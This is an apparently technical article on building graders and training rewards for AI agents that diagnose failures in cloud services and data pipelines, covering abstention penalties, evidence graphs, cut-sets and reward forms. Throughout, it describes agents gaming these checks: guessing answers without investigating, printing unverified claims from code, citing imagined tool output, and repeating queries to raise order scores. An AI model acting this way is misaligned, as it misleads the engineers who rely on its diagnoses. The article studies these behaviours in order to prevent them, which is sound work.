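An agent can also guess well because one cause is much more common than the others. Suppose a delay in the code explains 70% of the cases in which a service becomes slow without logging errors, and a network delay explains the other 30%. An agent that always reports a code delay scores 0.7 without investigating. If investigating leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, it adds only 0.2 to that score. If the builder makes the two causes equally common, always naming the same one scores 0.5, and the gain from investigating doubles to 0.4. With four equally common causes, always naming the same one scores 0.25.

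The cases must match in everything the agent can see with little effort, including the wording of the description and the first alerts. If every network delay also raises an alert on a neighboring service, the agent can learn to identify the delay from that alert instead. Wang and colleagues give an example of a good pair from OnlineBoutique, where a service can run out of processing capacity because of external load or a defect in its code, and the agent has to read the source code to tell which.

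A stricter grader gives credit only when the agent diagnoses both cases in a pair correctly, in separate attempts. An agent that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that picks at random between the two causes scores 0.25. An agent that is right 90% of the time on each case scores 0.81. However, a sound investigation of one case earns no credit if the agent fails on the other.

Balanced cases also teach the agent the wrong frequencies. If code delays cause 70% of slowdowns, an agent with inconclusive evidence should lean toward that explanation, but one trained on balanced pairs may not. Operators can supply the real frequencies when they deploy the agent. Balancing may also lose little, because injected faults are often a poor match for natural ones. Kwok and colleagues compared their injected faults with a small set of incidents from real user reports and found no fault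 families in common.

### Letting the agent decline to answer

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an agent loses nothing by guessing when it has no idea. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that changes this. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the agent should answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper's own example lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which does not match its formula.) An agent whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

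p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 0.75. In the slow-service example, always reporting the cause behind 70% of cases now earns −0.2 on average, so the agent does better by abstaining, even if the builder has not balanced the causes. If an investigation raises the agent's confidence to 95%, answering earns 0.8 on average.

The penalty rule can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. In a DataTrace pilot, GPT-4o-mini always answered and found the right object in 40% of runs. GPT-5-mini answered in 40% of runs and was right in 88% of those, or about 35% of all runs. If a missing answer counts as abstention, the rule gives GPT-4o-mini −1.4 points per run and GPT-5-mini about +0.2. But Kwok and colleagues found that missing answers became rare when agents had more steps, so most of them were unfinished investigations rather than deliberate abstentions.

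In training, the penalty works only if the agent sometimes abstains. Many training methods, including the one Kwok and colleagues use, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group is either right or wrong, rewards of 1 and −3 then have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. But an agent that is right less than 75% of the time at the start of training can get more reward by always abstaining, and it may learn to do that before it learns to investigate.

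A fixed penalty also sets a single level of confidence at which answering is worthwhile, but teams need different levels for different actions. A team might accept a 50% chance of being right for a lead that an engineer will check, but require 90% before an automatic restart. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt, with a penalty of 1 for the 50% threshold and 9 for the 90% one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method with thresholds in the prompt failed to produce distinct behavior at different thresholds. The paper introduces a method that trains models to adapt their decisions to the stated threshold.

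A well-calibrated agent, whose confidence matches how often it is right, can still skip the investigation when it starts with a strong prior. Suppose one cause explains 95% of the incidents with a certain symptom. Under the penalty of 3, naming that cause immediately earns an average reward of 0.8. An investigation that raises the chance of being right to 99% earns 0.96, minus the deduction for its calls. If that deduction is more than 0.16, guessing is the better policy. To make the average reward for guessing negative, the penalty would have to exceed 19, and the agent would also withhold many diagnoses that engineers could have used.

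When a clue always reveals the cause, no penalty for wrong answers will deter guessing. GPT-5 was never wrong about the renamed columns in the pilot, so it would have lost nothing under any of these rules. A grader can detect such unsupported answers only by checking what the agent observed.

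## Writing down the evidence a diagnosis requires

To check whether an agent observed the necessary evidence, a grader needs a written reference that lists what each case requires. If the reference requires too little evidence, an agent can guess the cause and still get credit for investigating. If it accepts only one route to the diagnosis, agents that investigate soundly by another route lose credit. Benchmark builders have written these references by hand, derived them by tracing forward from an injected fault, or computed them from a map of dependencies.

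### An evidence graph for one case

Wang and colleagues write down the required evidence by hand, as a graph for each case in Cloud-OpsBench. In case service/50, requests to OnlineBoutique's currency service can't reach its Pods because of the same kind of mismatch as in the shipping service described earlier. The Kubernetes Service selects Pods with two labels, `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`, but the Pods lack the second. The Service therefore has no endpoints, which are the network addresses of the Pods it can send requests to.

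The annotators divide the diagnosis into milestones, each a fact that the agent has to establish:

- M1: the Service's endpoint list is empty.
- M2: the Service's selector requires both labels. An agent can learn this by describing the Service or by requesting a wide listing of it.
- M3: the Pods lack `env=production`. A Pod listing with labels switched on shows this, as does a description of the Pod or of the Deployment that creates it.
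- M4: the application's configuration file shows the selector and the Pods' labels together.

A formula states which combinations are enough:

M1 AND [M4 OR (M2 AND M3)]

The agent must see the symptom and either read the configuration file or look up the selector and the labels separately. The graph also records that M1 is a prerequisite for the configuration checks, while M2 and M3 can come in either order. The formula does not include these prerequisites, so an agent that reads the configuration first can still complete the evidence.

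Each milestone has a list of accepted evidence bundles, and any one complete bundle establishes the milestone. A bundle contains one or more observations. For each observation, the annotators specify the tool, the permitted arguments and, where necessary, a condition on the returned data. The arguments matter because, for example, a Pod listing without the option that shows labels does not reveal a label mismatch. When a fact can be established only by combining two observations, the bundle requires both.

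To write a graph, the annotators use the known fault to decide where to look. For a routing fault, the relevant objects include the Service's configuration, gateway routes, connection addresses and backend Pods. For a code defect, they include the source code, error logs and performance symptoms. The annotators choose the milestones from this material, making separate milestones of any facts that an agent could learn independently. They then scan every stored tool response for the case, an average of 1,708 per case on TrainTicket, to find all the outputs that reveal each fact.

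The graph also depends on how much proof its builder demands. An agent that has compared the selector in service/50 with the Pods' labels can work out that the endpoint list must be empty, but the formula still requires it to observe M1. Wang and colleagues want a chain of evidence from the reported symptom to the fault that can support both a report and a repair. A builder who only wants to catch agents that guess could drop M1.

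### What the annotations cost and how reliable they are

The 754 graphs contain about 7,000 bundles, with about three milestones per case and three accepted bundles per milestone. A program checks that each formula and its prerequisites are consistent, then replays every bundle against the stored data to confirm that the queries return the results specified in the annotation.

Replay can't show whether the annotators chose the right facts, so the two auditors also reviewed each graph. They checked whether the milestones were sufficient and suitably detailed, and whether the formula and prerequisites were correct. They also looked for other tools that could establish the same fact, such as a startup log instead of an object description. The review changed about 71 of the graphs.

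The later audit of unsupported correct answers showed that the reviewers had still missed some valid routes. A missing route lowers an agent's score slightly on a leaderboard, but in training it can teach the agent to avoid a method that works. A builder can reduce this risk by running several models before training begins, reading a sample of the correct answers that the reference marks as unsupported, and adding any valid routes to the reference.

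### Tracing the fault forward

Fang and colleagues use a protocol called PAVE to label the route by which a failure spreads. PAVE relies on forward verification, their term for reasoning from a known cause to its effects. An agent starts from a symptom that could have many causes, but whoever injected the fault knows where it started and only has to establish, at each step, where the disturbance went next.

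Suppose a builder slows down the service that assigns seats in a train-booking system. The builder first confirms that the seat service became slower than it was before the fault, then examines the services that call it and keeps those that slowed down as a result. The builder repeats the check on the callers of those services until the path reaches the failure that users see. A service that calls the seat service but was unaffected stays out of the graph.

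Software can write down the required evidence for hundreds of cases, as public dataset descriptions show. *ops-lite*, published anonymously under the name anon-ops, describes 500 cases on three test systems. A detector first confirms that each fault is observable end to end. A program then starts from a registered description of the fault and lists its effects layer by layer, which produces a causal graph of the affected services. The graphs average about four services and four links. *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a dataset that uses the same software platform, allows up to 15 steps from the fault and includes telemetry from before and during the fault.

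Forward tracing doesn't require an annotator for each case. Instead, people describe each kind of fault and how it spreads, then reuse that description for many cases. But a mistake in one description can mislabel all of those cases. The May 2026 release of OpenRCA2 v1 has regenerated causal graphs, so anyone comparing scores over time should record which version of the graphs the grader used.

The method also needs a known starting time and a healthy period for comparison. Gopal and Krishnan point out that the original OpenRCA provides neither a fault-injection time nor a verified clean period, so a builder could not directly apply forward tracing to its cases. Both newer datasets drop cases whose graphs contain cycles, which excludes failures that happen in production, such as those in which an overloaded service causes retries that overload it further.

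A propagation path also doesn't fully specify the required evidence, because it records what happened but not which query would reveal it. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* argues that process labels should contain the structure of the failure and the evidence for each step. In the seat-service example, the builder would have to list the observations accepted as evidence for the link between the seat service and its caller. A trace showing the caller waiting for the seat service would be stronger evidence than two latency graphs rising at the same time.

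Even a simple fault can have several causal paths. *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (OperationsPAI, 2026) stores a verified causal chain with each injected fault. Its sample entry is a processor overload in a hotel-booking system's search service, with alarms at the search service and the front end. The entry gives a count of three path outlines for this fault, so a grader whose reference contains only one of them could reject a valid account of the failure.

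### Computing the path from declared dependencies

The path is easier to compute in data pipelines because they declare many of their dependencies. For example, the SQL that defines a view names the tables the view reads. In DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues use a program to turn this code and the database's catalog into a graph. Its nodes include tables, columns, views, tests, logs and incident reports, and its edges record relations such as one view depending on another.

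The generator makes each task by injecting one of 21 kinds of fault into one object in a working pipeline. It then reruns the pipeline and records what goes wrong downstream. The injection record identifies the root cause, and the graph provides the lineage path, which is the chain of dependencies between the cause and the symptom.

In the exchange-rate case, the path runs from the table of rates to the converted payments, the revenue table and then the dashboard figure. The required evidence is the rates, the payments and the revenue table. The task also contains decoys (planted false leads), including a view that only passes the payments through and an issue report blaming the dashboard's query.

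This method needs no human annotation, so a builder can easily add faults to the same pipeline. It has also had less human review. Kwok and colleagues designed an expert audit but have tried it only with simulated raters.

The approach is harder to apply to cloud services because a failure can spread through connections that nobody declared. Two services that never exchange a request can still slow each other down by competing for the same machine. A graph built from recorded calls would have no edge between them.

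### Evidence that rules out other causes

A lineage path describes how the true cause produced the symptom, but it doesn't include the evidence that would rule out the alternatives. In the exchange-rate case, an agent could open all three required tables without checking the dates on the rates. It would have full coverage but no reason to prefer the rates over the dashboard query as the cause. Another agent could open only the rates table and find the fault by noticing that the table was supplying the previous day's values. Its coverage would be one third, so the grader would mark its answer as unsupported.

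A better definition of the required evidence is an evidence cut-set, the smallest set of observations that separates the true cause from every decoy. Here a decoy is any plausible alternative cause, whether or not someone planted it. Let h* be the true cause and r(q, h) the result that query q would return if h were the cause. A set of queries S separates h* from the decoys if, for every decoy h, S contains at least one query q for which

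r(q, h*) ≠ r(q, h)

The slow product catalog in codedefect/69 shows how this works. This table gives the results one would expect from three possible causes:

| Observation | Delay in the code | Network delay at the Pod | Busy loop in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency alert | High | High | High |
| Error log | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
| Processor use | Normal | Normal | High |
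| Source file | Three-second sleep | No defect | Busy loop |

The latency alert and the error log look the same in all three columns, so they don't help tell the causes apart. Processor use rules out the busy loop but not the network delay. The source file rules out both, so it forms a cut-set on its own. The agent that diagnosed this case correctly had read the alert and the log but not the source file.

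A grader should accept any set of observations that separates the causes, even if a smaller set would do. An agent that found normal processor use and normal network delay would also have ruled out both alternatives in the table. It should get credit for that sound argument by elimination even if it never read the source file. Whether the argument is good enough for a repair is a separate decision, because an engineer would still have to find the sleep in the code.

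The cut-set is a better definition because it depends on what else could have gone wrong, and a diagnosis, unlike a guess, takes those alternatives into account. But it is harder to construct, because the builder has to list the plausible alternatives and know what each would have looked like. With fault injection, the builder can introduce each alternative into the same system, run the same queries and compare the results, ignoring differences such as timestamps and generated Pod names. If the builder forgets an alternative, the cut-set may be too small.

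The DataTrace scores use the simpler lineage path, so they do not show that an agent ruled out the decoys. A builder with a computed path can improve it by checking whether it distinguishes the actual cause from each plausible alternative, and adding an observation wherever it does not. Many cases will need only one or two additions.

### Which cases to admit

Even a careful reference is useless if the fault had no effect, so Cloud-OpsBench verifies every injected fault before admitting a case. One AI agent checks the running system and, if a check fails, reports what was missing. A second agent can then choose a different target or a stronger disturbance, but it can't change the fault's mechanism or relax the checks. Wang and colleagues reject a plan after three unsuccessful corrections, which is why they dropped the 46 plans mentioned earlier.

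*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* lost far more cases, in part because it sampled faults at random and required each one to worsen the success rate or response time that users experienced. Only 25 of its 31 planned fault types did so consistently. A builder can therefore expect the loss rate to depend on how faults are chosen and what counts as a failure.

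The agent must also be able to reach the required evidence through its tools. Wang and colleagues keep a case only if all the required facts are observable through the 12 tools they provide. Kwok and colleagues require that an oracle, a solver with access to the answer, can solve each generated task. The evidence an agent can reach can change when a team deploys it with different permissions. In Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, removing access to source code lowered every tested model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. If an agent will work without source code, its training cases should not require it to read any.

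The data an agent can reach may not be enough to identify the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) demonstrates this with 108 pairs of failures in AI agents' own workflows. The two failures in each pair end with the same symptom but begin at different steps. When Zhu and Pu hid the part of the record that showed the faulty decision, the two records became identical byte for byte. No investigation could then tell the failures apart, but a grader with hidden labels would still mark one answer right and the other wrong.

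Zhu and Pu also found that visible symptoms don't reliably indicate whether a case is solvable. Five models that saw only basic metadata about each run detected failures almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, but identified the step where the failure began in at most 0.5% of cases. An admission check that confirms only that a run visibly failed would accept such cases. The builder should compare the stored responses for each plausible cause and reject any case where no available query can distinguish the causes, unless the task gives credit for saying that the evidence is inconclusive.

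Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* alleges a similar defect in the original OpenRCA. In one incident it examines, components IG01 and IG02 show nearly identical patterns, and IG01's latency fell during the failure. Traversal publishes a competing benchmark, so it stands to gain from the criticism, but anyone with the dataset can check the telemetry.

Cases can also be too easy to need an evidence requirement. *Rethinking the Evaluation* tested a rule that counts the alerts from each service and blames the service with the most. On one set of TrainTicket failures, this rule picked the right service in 93% of cases, versus 87% for the specialized method published with the dataset. The faulty service usually had the most prominent symptom, so an agent had little need to trace the failure back to its source. The ops-lite builders remove some of these easy cases by excluding those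 with very short propagation paths. Running the alert-counting rule on every candidate case would identify more of them.

### Frozen snapshots and live systems

Wang and colleagues can list every accepted observation because their agents query stored responses. Each snapshot combines the state of the broken system with logs, events and metrics from between the last healthy check and the confirmed failure, so an agent can still see a change over time, such as memory use growing before a crash. The files are small, averaging 3.46 MiB per case for OnlineBoutique and 8.75 MiB for TrainTicket.

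Snapshots also take much less work to use in training. In a live test system, every attempt requires restoring the system, generating normal traffic, injecting the fault and confirming that it took effect, so eight attempts at one task require eight of these cycles. With a snapshot, the builder goes through the cycle once.

A snapshot's main disadvantage is that it covers only the queries its builders anticipated. Cloud-OpsBench's interface treats equivalent requests as the same query, but it returns an error or an empty result for anything outside its stored set. An empty result can mislead an agent because it may look like proof that a log contains no errors, so the interface should return a message that the data are unavailable. Agents also can't test an explanation by changing the system, for instance by correcting a label and checking whether the endpoints return.

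A live system allows such tests, but the reference has to be more flexible. An agent may write a query that nobody anticipated, and the same fault may be more severe in one run than in another. The builder can state each fact as a condition on the returned data, such as an empty endpoint list for the currency service, instead of listing accepted queries. Conditions that depend on an exact latency or a generated Pod name will not hold across runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that variation between runs is useful for testing robustness. A team could train on snapshots and keep a smaller set of live faults for the final evaluation.

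### Incidents known only from a written review

Real incidents have no injection record, but the repair can sometimes identify the cause instead. For DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues searched public code repositories for changes that fixed a failure, and kept only those where the earlier version reproduced the symptom and the later version did not. This test confirms that the symptom went away, but a fix can hide a symptom without removing its cause, as the standard patches described earlier often did. An engineer should check that the change removed the defect before using it as the label.

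A team that has only a written review of a cloud outage can try to recreate the outage by injecting the reported cause into a test system and comparing the resulting symptoms with those in the review. If the symptoms match, the team can work out what evidence a diagnosis requires, as it would for any injected fault. If they don't, either the test system differs from production in some important way or the review names the wrong cause.

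If an incident is impractical to recreate but its telemetry survives, an engineer can turn the review into a list of facts and run a query to confirm each one. The engineer should leave out anything responders learned only later from sources the agent cannot reach. A coarse list may be the best available. AIOps2025, a set of 400 cases described in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark*, scores the root-cause component and the key evidence from each type of data. That evidence is scored from the agent's reasoning, but a builder who wants to catch guesses should check for it in the tool record.

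These references will be less certain than ones from injected faults, so a team should report results on them separately. Kwok and colleagues similarly keep open-ended questions that have no computed evidence path off their main leaderboard. If the telemetry has expired and the team can't recreate the failure, the case is useless for training because the agent would have nothing to query.

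## Checking the tool record against the required evidence

Once a builder has written down the required evidence, a program can search each tool record for it. The program has to check both the agent's call and the data that came back. In service/50, the currency-service case, an agent can list the Pods with their labels to see that they lack `env=production`. But if it names the wrong namespace (a division of a Kubernetes cluster), it may get an empty list, which doesn't show the missing label even though the right tool appears in the log.

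A check that a label is missing should require the output to show the name of a currency-service Pod and its labels, without `env=production` among them. If the check only requires that `env=production` not appear in the output, an empty list or an error message will also pass. The check also has to distinguish a Service that has no endpoints from a lookup that failed.

A tool call with a wrong argument can also return real data unrelated to the incident. Wang and colleagues describe agents that test a connection on the wrong port. The connection fails, and an agent may mistake the failure for a symptom and misdiagnose the incident. A checker that looks only for a failed connection would count this test as evidence, so the accepted arguments have to include the port.

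An agent's software may shorten long tool results before passing them to the model. If it cuts a listing after 500 lines and the relevant label is on line 900, the label never reaches the model, even though the tool returned it. The checker should therefore run on the text the model received.

DataTrace uses a looser rule. Its tools log which tables, columns and other objects the agent inspected, and the agent earns credit for each logged object on the evidence path. In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues replaced some tool outputs with a notice that access was restricted. The notice contained no rows, definitions or log text, but the agent still earned credit for those calls. The rule doesn't check what the tools return, so a builder who wants to train on it should add that check.

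### Agents that search the data with code

The check is harder when agents write their own code. Gopal and Krishnan estimate that half an hour of telemetry in OpenRCA takes up roughly 2 GB, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent writes code to search the files and sees only what the code prints.

Opening a file therefore does little to prove that an agent saw the required evidence. Suppose the required fact is that the catalog service slowed down at 14:05. A script that prints each service's latency minute by minute shows this. A script that reads the same file but prints only the three largest anomalies does not show it if the catalog service ranks fourth, and neither does one that prints a single average for the half hour. In their audit of wrong diagnoses, Gopal and Krishnan similarly separate the anomalous rows an agent retrieved from those that were in the files but missing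 from its output.

The agent also controls what its code prints, so a script can print "the Pods lack env=production" without reading anything. To catch this, the environment can log which rows the script read, and the checker can calculate the expected value from those rows and compare it with the printed one. A simpler solution is to give the agent fixed query tools, as Cloud-OpsBench does, because the environment then produces every result.

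### Ignoring the agent's own account

Nothing else the agent writes should count as evidence either. The 16 reasoning failures in Riddell and colleagues' catalog include citing alerts or logs that do not exist and treating imagined tool output as real. A grader that relied on the agent's summary could give credit for evidence the agent never collected.

The tool record includes some of the agent's own writing. Riddell and colleagues required agents to include a justification as an argument in every tool call, so a call that looks up one service might contain a theory about another. A checker should use the arguments only to establish what the agent asked for, and search only the returned data for facts. In DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues similarly calculate coverage from the tools' log rather than from the evidence agents list when they submit a diagnosis.

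Grading the returned data also prevents a model from earning credit for general knowledge alone. That knowledge may be enough to state that a Service without endpoints often has a mismatched label, but the model needs a query to identify which label is missing in this case.

### Coverage, closure and order

Once the checker has established which facts the agent observed, it has to score them. Wang and colleagues use three scores. Milestone coverage, their version of evidence coverage, gives partial credit. Evidence closure records whether the evidence is complete. Order consistency measures coverage but counts only the facts the agent observed in an acceptable order.

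The formula for service/50 is M1 AND [M4 OR (M2 AND M3)]. M1 is the empty endpoint list, M2 the Service's selector, M3 the Pods' labels, and M4 the configuration file that shows the selector and labels together. To calculate coverage, each observed milestone gets 1 and each missing one gets 0. An AND takes the average of its parts, and an OR takes the highest:

coverage = [M1 + max(M4, (M2 + M3)/2)] / 2

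Closure is 1 if coverage is 1, and 0 otherwise. The order score uses the same formula, but a milestone counts only if the agent observed it after its prerequisites or in the same call. Here M1 has to come before the other three. An agent that sees a fact too early can still earn order credit by looking it up again later.

| Facts observed, in order | Coverage | Closure | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
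| M1, M2, M3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M1, M4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M1, M2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| M1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| M2, M3, M1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent that saw M1 and M2 scores [1 + max(0, 1/2)]/2 = 0.75. The first two agents both get full marks, though they took different routes. With a simple count of milestones, the second agent would have scored only two out of four.

The two agents that each saw a single fact show a weakness of coverage. One saw only the empty endpoint list, a symptom with several possible causes, while the other read the configuration file and saw the mismatch itself. Both score 0.5 because coverage depends on a fact's place in the formula, not on how many explanations the fact rules out. A builder who wants to give partial credit could put more weight on facts that distinguish between causes.

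Agents with similar coverage can differ widely in closure. On OnlineBoutique, average coverage was 0.70 for GPT-5 and 0.72 for Qwen3-14B, but GPT-5 collected all the required evidence in 39% of cases, compared with 55% for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 more often collected part of the evidence and stopped.

The order score is harder to justify. The agent in the last row looked up the selector and the labels, then confirmed that the endpoint list was empty. Its diagnosis is as well supported as the first agent's, but its order score is 0.5. To raise that to 1, it would have to repeat both lookups or read the configuration file, and on a frozen snapshot it would learn nothing new about the mismatch from either. Training on this score could teach an agent to start from the symptom, as intended, but could also teach it to repeat queries.

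The order score can also miss an improvement. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls, and again in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On OnlineBoutique, the model gathered all the required evidence in 68% of cases with the basic loop and 83% with Codex, but the average order score was 0.76 for both. Order is useful for studying how an agent works, but it is a poor test of whether the evidence supports a diagnosis. It matters more on a live system, where a label the agent read before the failure began may have changed since.

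### Before the submission or before the first guess

These scores count everything the agent observed before it submitted its diagnosis. A stricter rule would count only what it observed before it first named the fault, whether in its own notes or elsewhere. That rule would penalize a normal way of investigating. An engineer who sees an empty endpoint list may immediately suspect a label mismatch, then compare the labels to check.

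In Reflection, one of the setups that Wang and colleagues tested, the agent drafts a diagnosis, reviews it against the evidence it has collected, and can investigate further before it answers. Under the stricter rule, nothing it found after the draft would count. An agent could also get around the rule by leaving its first guess out of its notes.

Submission is therefore the better boundary for most graders. Kwok and colleagues also use it in their formal specification, where they define a lucky guess as a correct answer that the agent gives before covering the evidence. The boundary should come earlier if the agent's guess can have consequences before submission. For example, an agent should have the evidence before it posts a suspected cause to the engineers on call or restarts a service.

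### Recall, precision and F1

Instead of a formula with alternatives, DataTrace has a single set of required objects for each task. Evidence recall is its name for evidence coverage, and evidence precision measures how much of what the agent inspected was required:

recall = (required objects inspected) / (required objects)

precision = (required objects inspected) / (all objects inspected)

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

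In the exchange-rate case, the required objects are the rates, the converted payments and the revenue table. Three agents might score as follows:

| Objects inspected | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three required objects and three false leads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Rates and payments | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rates only | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

The second agent has a higher F1 score than the first, although the first covered the whole path and also checked the false leads. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a sound investigation can lose precision by ruling out other causes. In their pilot, precision stayed near 0.47 for both weak and strong models, which they attribute to broad scanning. But precision alone can't show whether an agent is opening everything or testing alternatives.

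Wang and colleagues' measure of efficiency, the share of tool calls that contribute required evidence, has a similar problem. On OnlineBoutique, the basic loop scored 0.57 and Codex scored 0.39, even though Codex collected all the required evidence more often. A builder can use precision and efficiency to find wasteful agents, but should not use either to judge whether a diagnosis is supported.

A checker should also record which tool call earned each credit. In Kwok and colleagues' worked example, the agent that read only the dashboard figure and a build log gets a recall of one third. Neither is one of the three required objects, so its recall should be 0 by the definition above. The agent fails either way, but a record of the credits would show where the one third came from.

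### The effect of the cut-off

The recall of 0.5 that DataTrace requires is an arbitrary cut-off, and the results depend heavily on it. Kwok and colleagues tried other cut-offs on 20,026 runs, a different and much larger set than the 896 runs in their main comparison:

| Recall needed | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.1% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
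| 0.9 | 79.2% |

The unsupported share rises in jumps because the evidence paths are short. Paths in DataTrace's main task pool have two to seven objects, so recall can take only a few values. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 makes another 28.6% of correct answers unsupported. On paths this short, the agents that gave those answers must have inspected either exactly half of the objects or four out of seven. If most had inspected exactly half, changing the rule from "at least half" to "more than half" would raise the unsupported share from 41% to nearly 70%.

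The ranking of fault types was more stable. Kwok and colleagues ranked them by unsupported share at each cut-off and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.843 over all pairs of cut-offs. A builder can therefore use a range of cut-offs to find the faults that agents tend to guess at, such as renamed columns, but a single rate means little unless the cut-off is stated.

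The cut-off matters even more in training, where it can determine which runs earn the evidence credit. An agent can reach a cut-off of one half by collecting whichever facts are easiest to find. A formula like the one for service/50 prevents this because it specifies which facts are sufficient.

### Using a model as a judge

Matching facts in a log does not show whether the agent had a good reason for a step or understood the result. A language model can judge both by reading the trajectory. Kwok and colleagues use one to measure reasoning recall, the share of reference steps that the agent both performed and justified. In ten runs on an e-commerce pipeline, GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis every time and reached 88% of the reference steps, but it performed and justified only 68%.

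To test the judge, Kwok and colleagues had a second model grade the same runs. The two judges' average scores were almost identical, at 0.679 and 0.687. But they often disagreed about individual runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each approve 68% of runs. They would agree on about 56% of runs by chance, and a kappa of 0.33 would mean that they agree on about 71% and disagree on the other 29%. Random errors in their verdicts tend to cancel out in an average over many runs. In training, however, each run gets its own reward, so a wrong verdict can directly reinforce the wrong behavior.

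Riddell and colleagues developed their judge more carefully. They first read 30 diagnoses and noted the reasoning problems, then refined their definitions of these problems over seven rounds. In each round, a person and a model judge both annotated 20 more diagnoses. The final prompt gave GPT-5 the definitions, examples and steps to follow, and required it to support each verdict with evidence from the trajectory. GPT-5 was not one of the models being tested, which reduced the risk of the judge favoring its own answers.

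Riddell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 in the final check, on 30 runs. The paper does not make clear whether this measures agreement between the two human reviewers or between the reviewers and GPT-5, so it is weak evidence that the judge was reliable. Still, other builders could usefully copy the repeated comparison with human annotations.

A judge that knows the true cause can be too generous. Gopal and Krishnan gave their audit agent the correct answer and asked it to reconstruct the evidence leading there. They warn that a model given the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not have singled out. This matters less when the aim is to find what a failed agent missed, but a judge of correct diagnoses could justify a lucky guess in the same way. It is safer to withhold the true cause from a judge that is deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

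Fixed rules should therefore decide whether the required facts appear in the tool record. A judge is more useful for comparing averages and choosing which runs people should read.

### Experts who need less evidence

One objection is that experienced engineers often make valid diagnoses from one telling symptom or by ruling out the alternatives. A checker that requires evidence from the faulty object itself would mark those diagnoses as unsupported. Wang and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they give such runs partial coverage and not closure because they want direct verification before a repair. That is a good reason if the agent's diagnosis will lead straight to a change in the system, but a weaker one if the agent only has to tell an engineer where to look.

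A grader meant to catch guesses needs to consider whether the symptom could have more than one cause. An empty endpoint list could, because the Pods might have the wrong labels or not be ready. A startup event showing that a required secret (a stored credential) is missing leaves much less doubt about the cause. Wang and colleagues themselves criticize agents that saw events like this and kept checking peripheral resources.

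A builder can include both kinds of expert reasoning in the required evidence as separate accepted routes. One route can be a telling event. Another can be an argument by elimination, with AND joining the observations that rule out each alternative. Many of these observations will be normal readings, so the checker has to confirm that the agent queried the right component over the right period and received actual data.

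Partial credit reduces the harm when the builder has missed a valid route, because an agent that takes that route will often observe some of the listed facts. But training will still favor the listed routes.

Kwok and colleagues looked for the same problem in the structure of their tasks. For each of the 64 tasks, a script chose a nearby symptom and traced every shortest route through the dependency graph to the cause. In the 7 tasks mentioned earlier, at least one of these routes covered less than half the required objects. Three of the 7 had several equally short routes, so an agent could take a route other than the one the grader checks for. The other four had one shortest route, but the required set was larger because it combined the paths from several symptoms.

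The script did not examine what any agent had done, so this result does not mean that the grader wrongly marked 7 in 64 diagnoses as unsupported. An agent on one of these routes might have inspected other required objects too. The figure is not an upper limit either, because the script ignored longer routes that might also be valid. It also did not assess whether a shortest route gives an agent enough evidence for a diagnosis.

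People have to read some of the runs the checker flags to find out how often it is wrong. Kwok and colleagues designed an audit form on which three experts judge whether the diagnosis is valid, whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant, and whether another path would be acceptable. The experts do not see the automatic scores. The sample should also include runs that passed, because an agent can open every required object without learning enough to support its answer.

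Sampling each fault type separately helps because missing routes tend to cluster. In DataTrace, the tasks with several shortest routes mostly involved null values or duplicate keys in databases where several tables join in parallel. If experts read 60 randomly chosen flagged runs for one fault type and find no valid diagnosis, then probably fewer than 5% of that type's flagged runs contain one. After adding any missing routes, the builder can rescore the saved tool records without rerunning the agents.

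## Combining correctness and evidence in one reward

A grader that measures both correctness and evidence coverage can score a guess lower than an investigation that reaches the same answer. The builder has to decide how much evidence coverage should count, and whether it should count at all when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Four forms of reward

The term 1[correct] is 1 if the diagnosis matches the known root cause and 0 otherwise. The weights w_c and w_g set how much correctness and evidence contribute to the reward.

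| Form | Reward |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | w_c × 1[correct] |
| Gate | w_c if the diagnosis is correct and coverage reaches a cut-off, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional bonus | 1[correct] × (w_c + w_g × coverage) |
| Additive | w_c × 1[correct] + w_g × coverage |

A correct diagnosis without supporting evidence earns nothing under a gate and partial credit under a conditional bonus. An additive reward also gives credit for evidence when the diagnosis is wrong.

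Kwok and colleagues use all three evidence rewards in DataTrace. To select example trajectories for training, they apply a gate that keeps only correct diagnoses covering at least half of the evidence path. Their main reinforcement-learning experiment uses the conditional bonus. They use an additive reward for a longer experiment in which a task generator keeps adapting to the agent's weaknesses.

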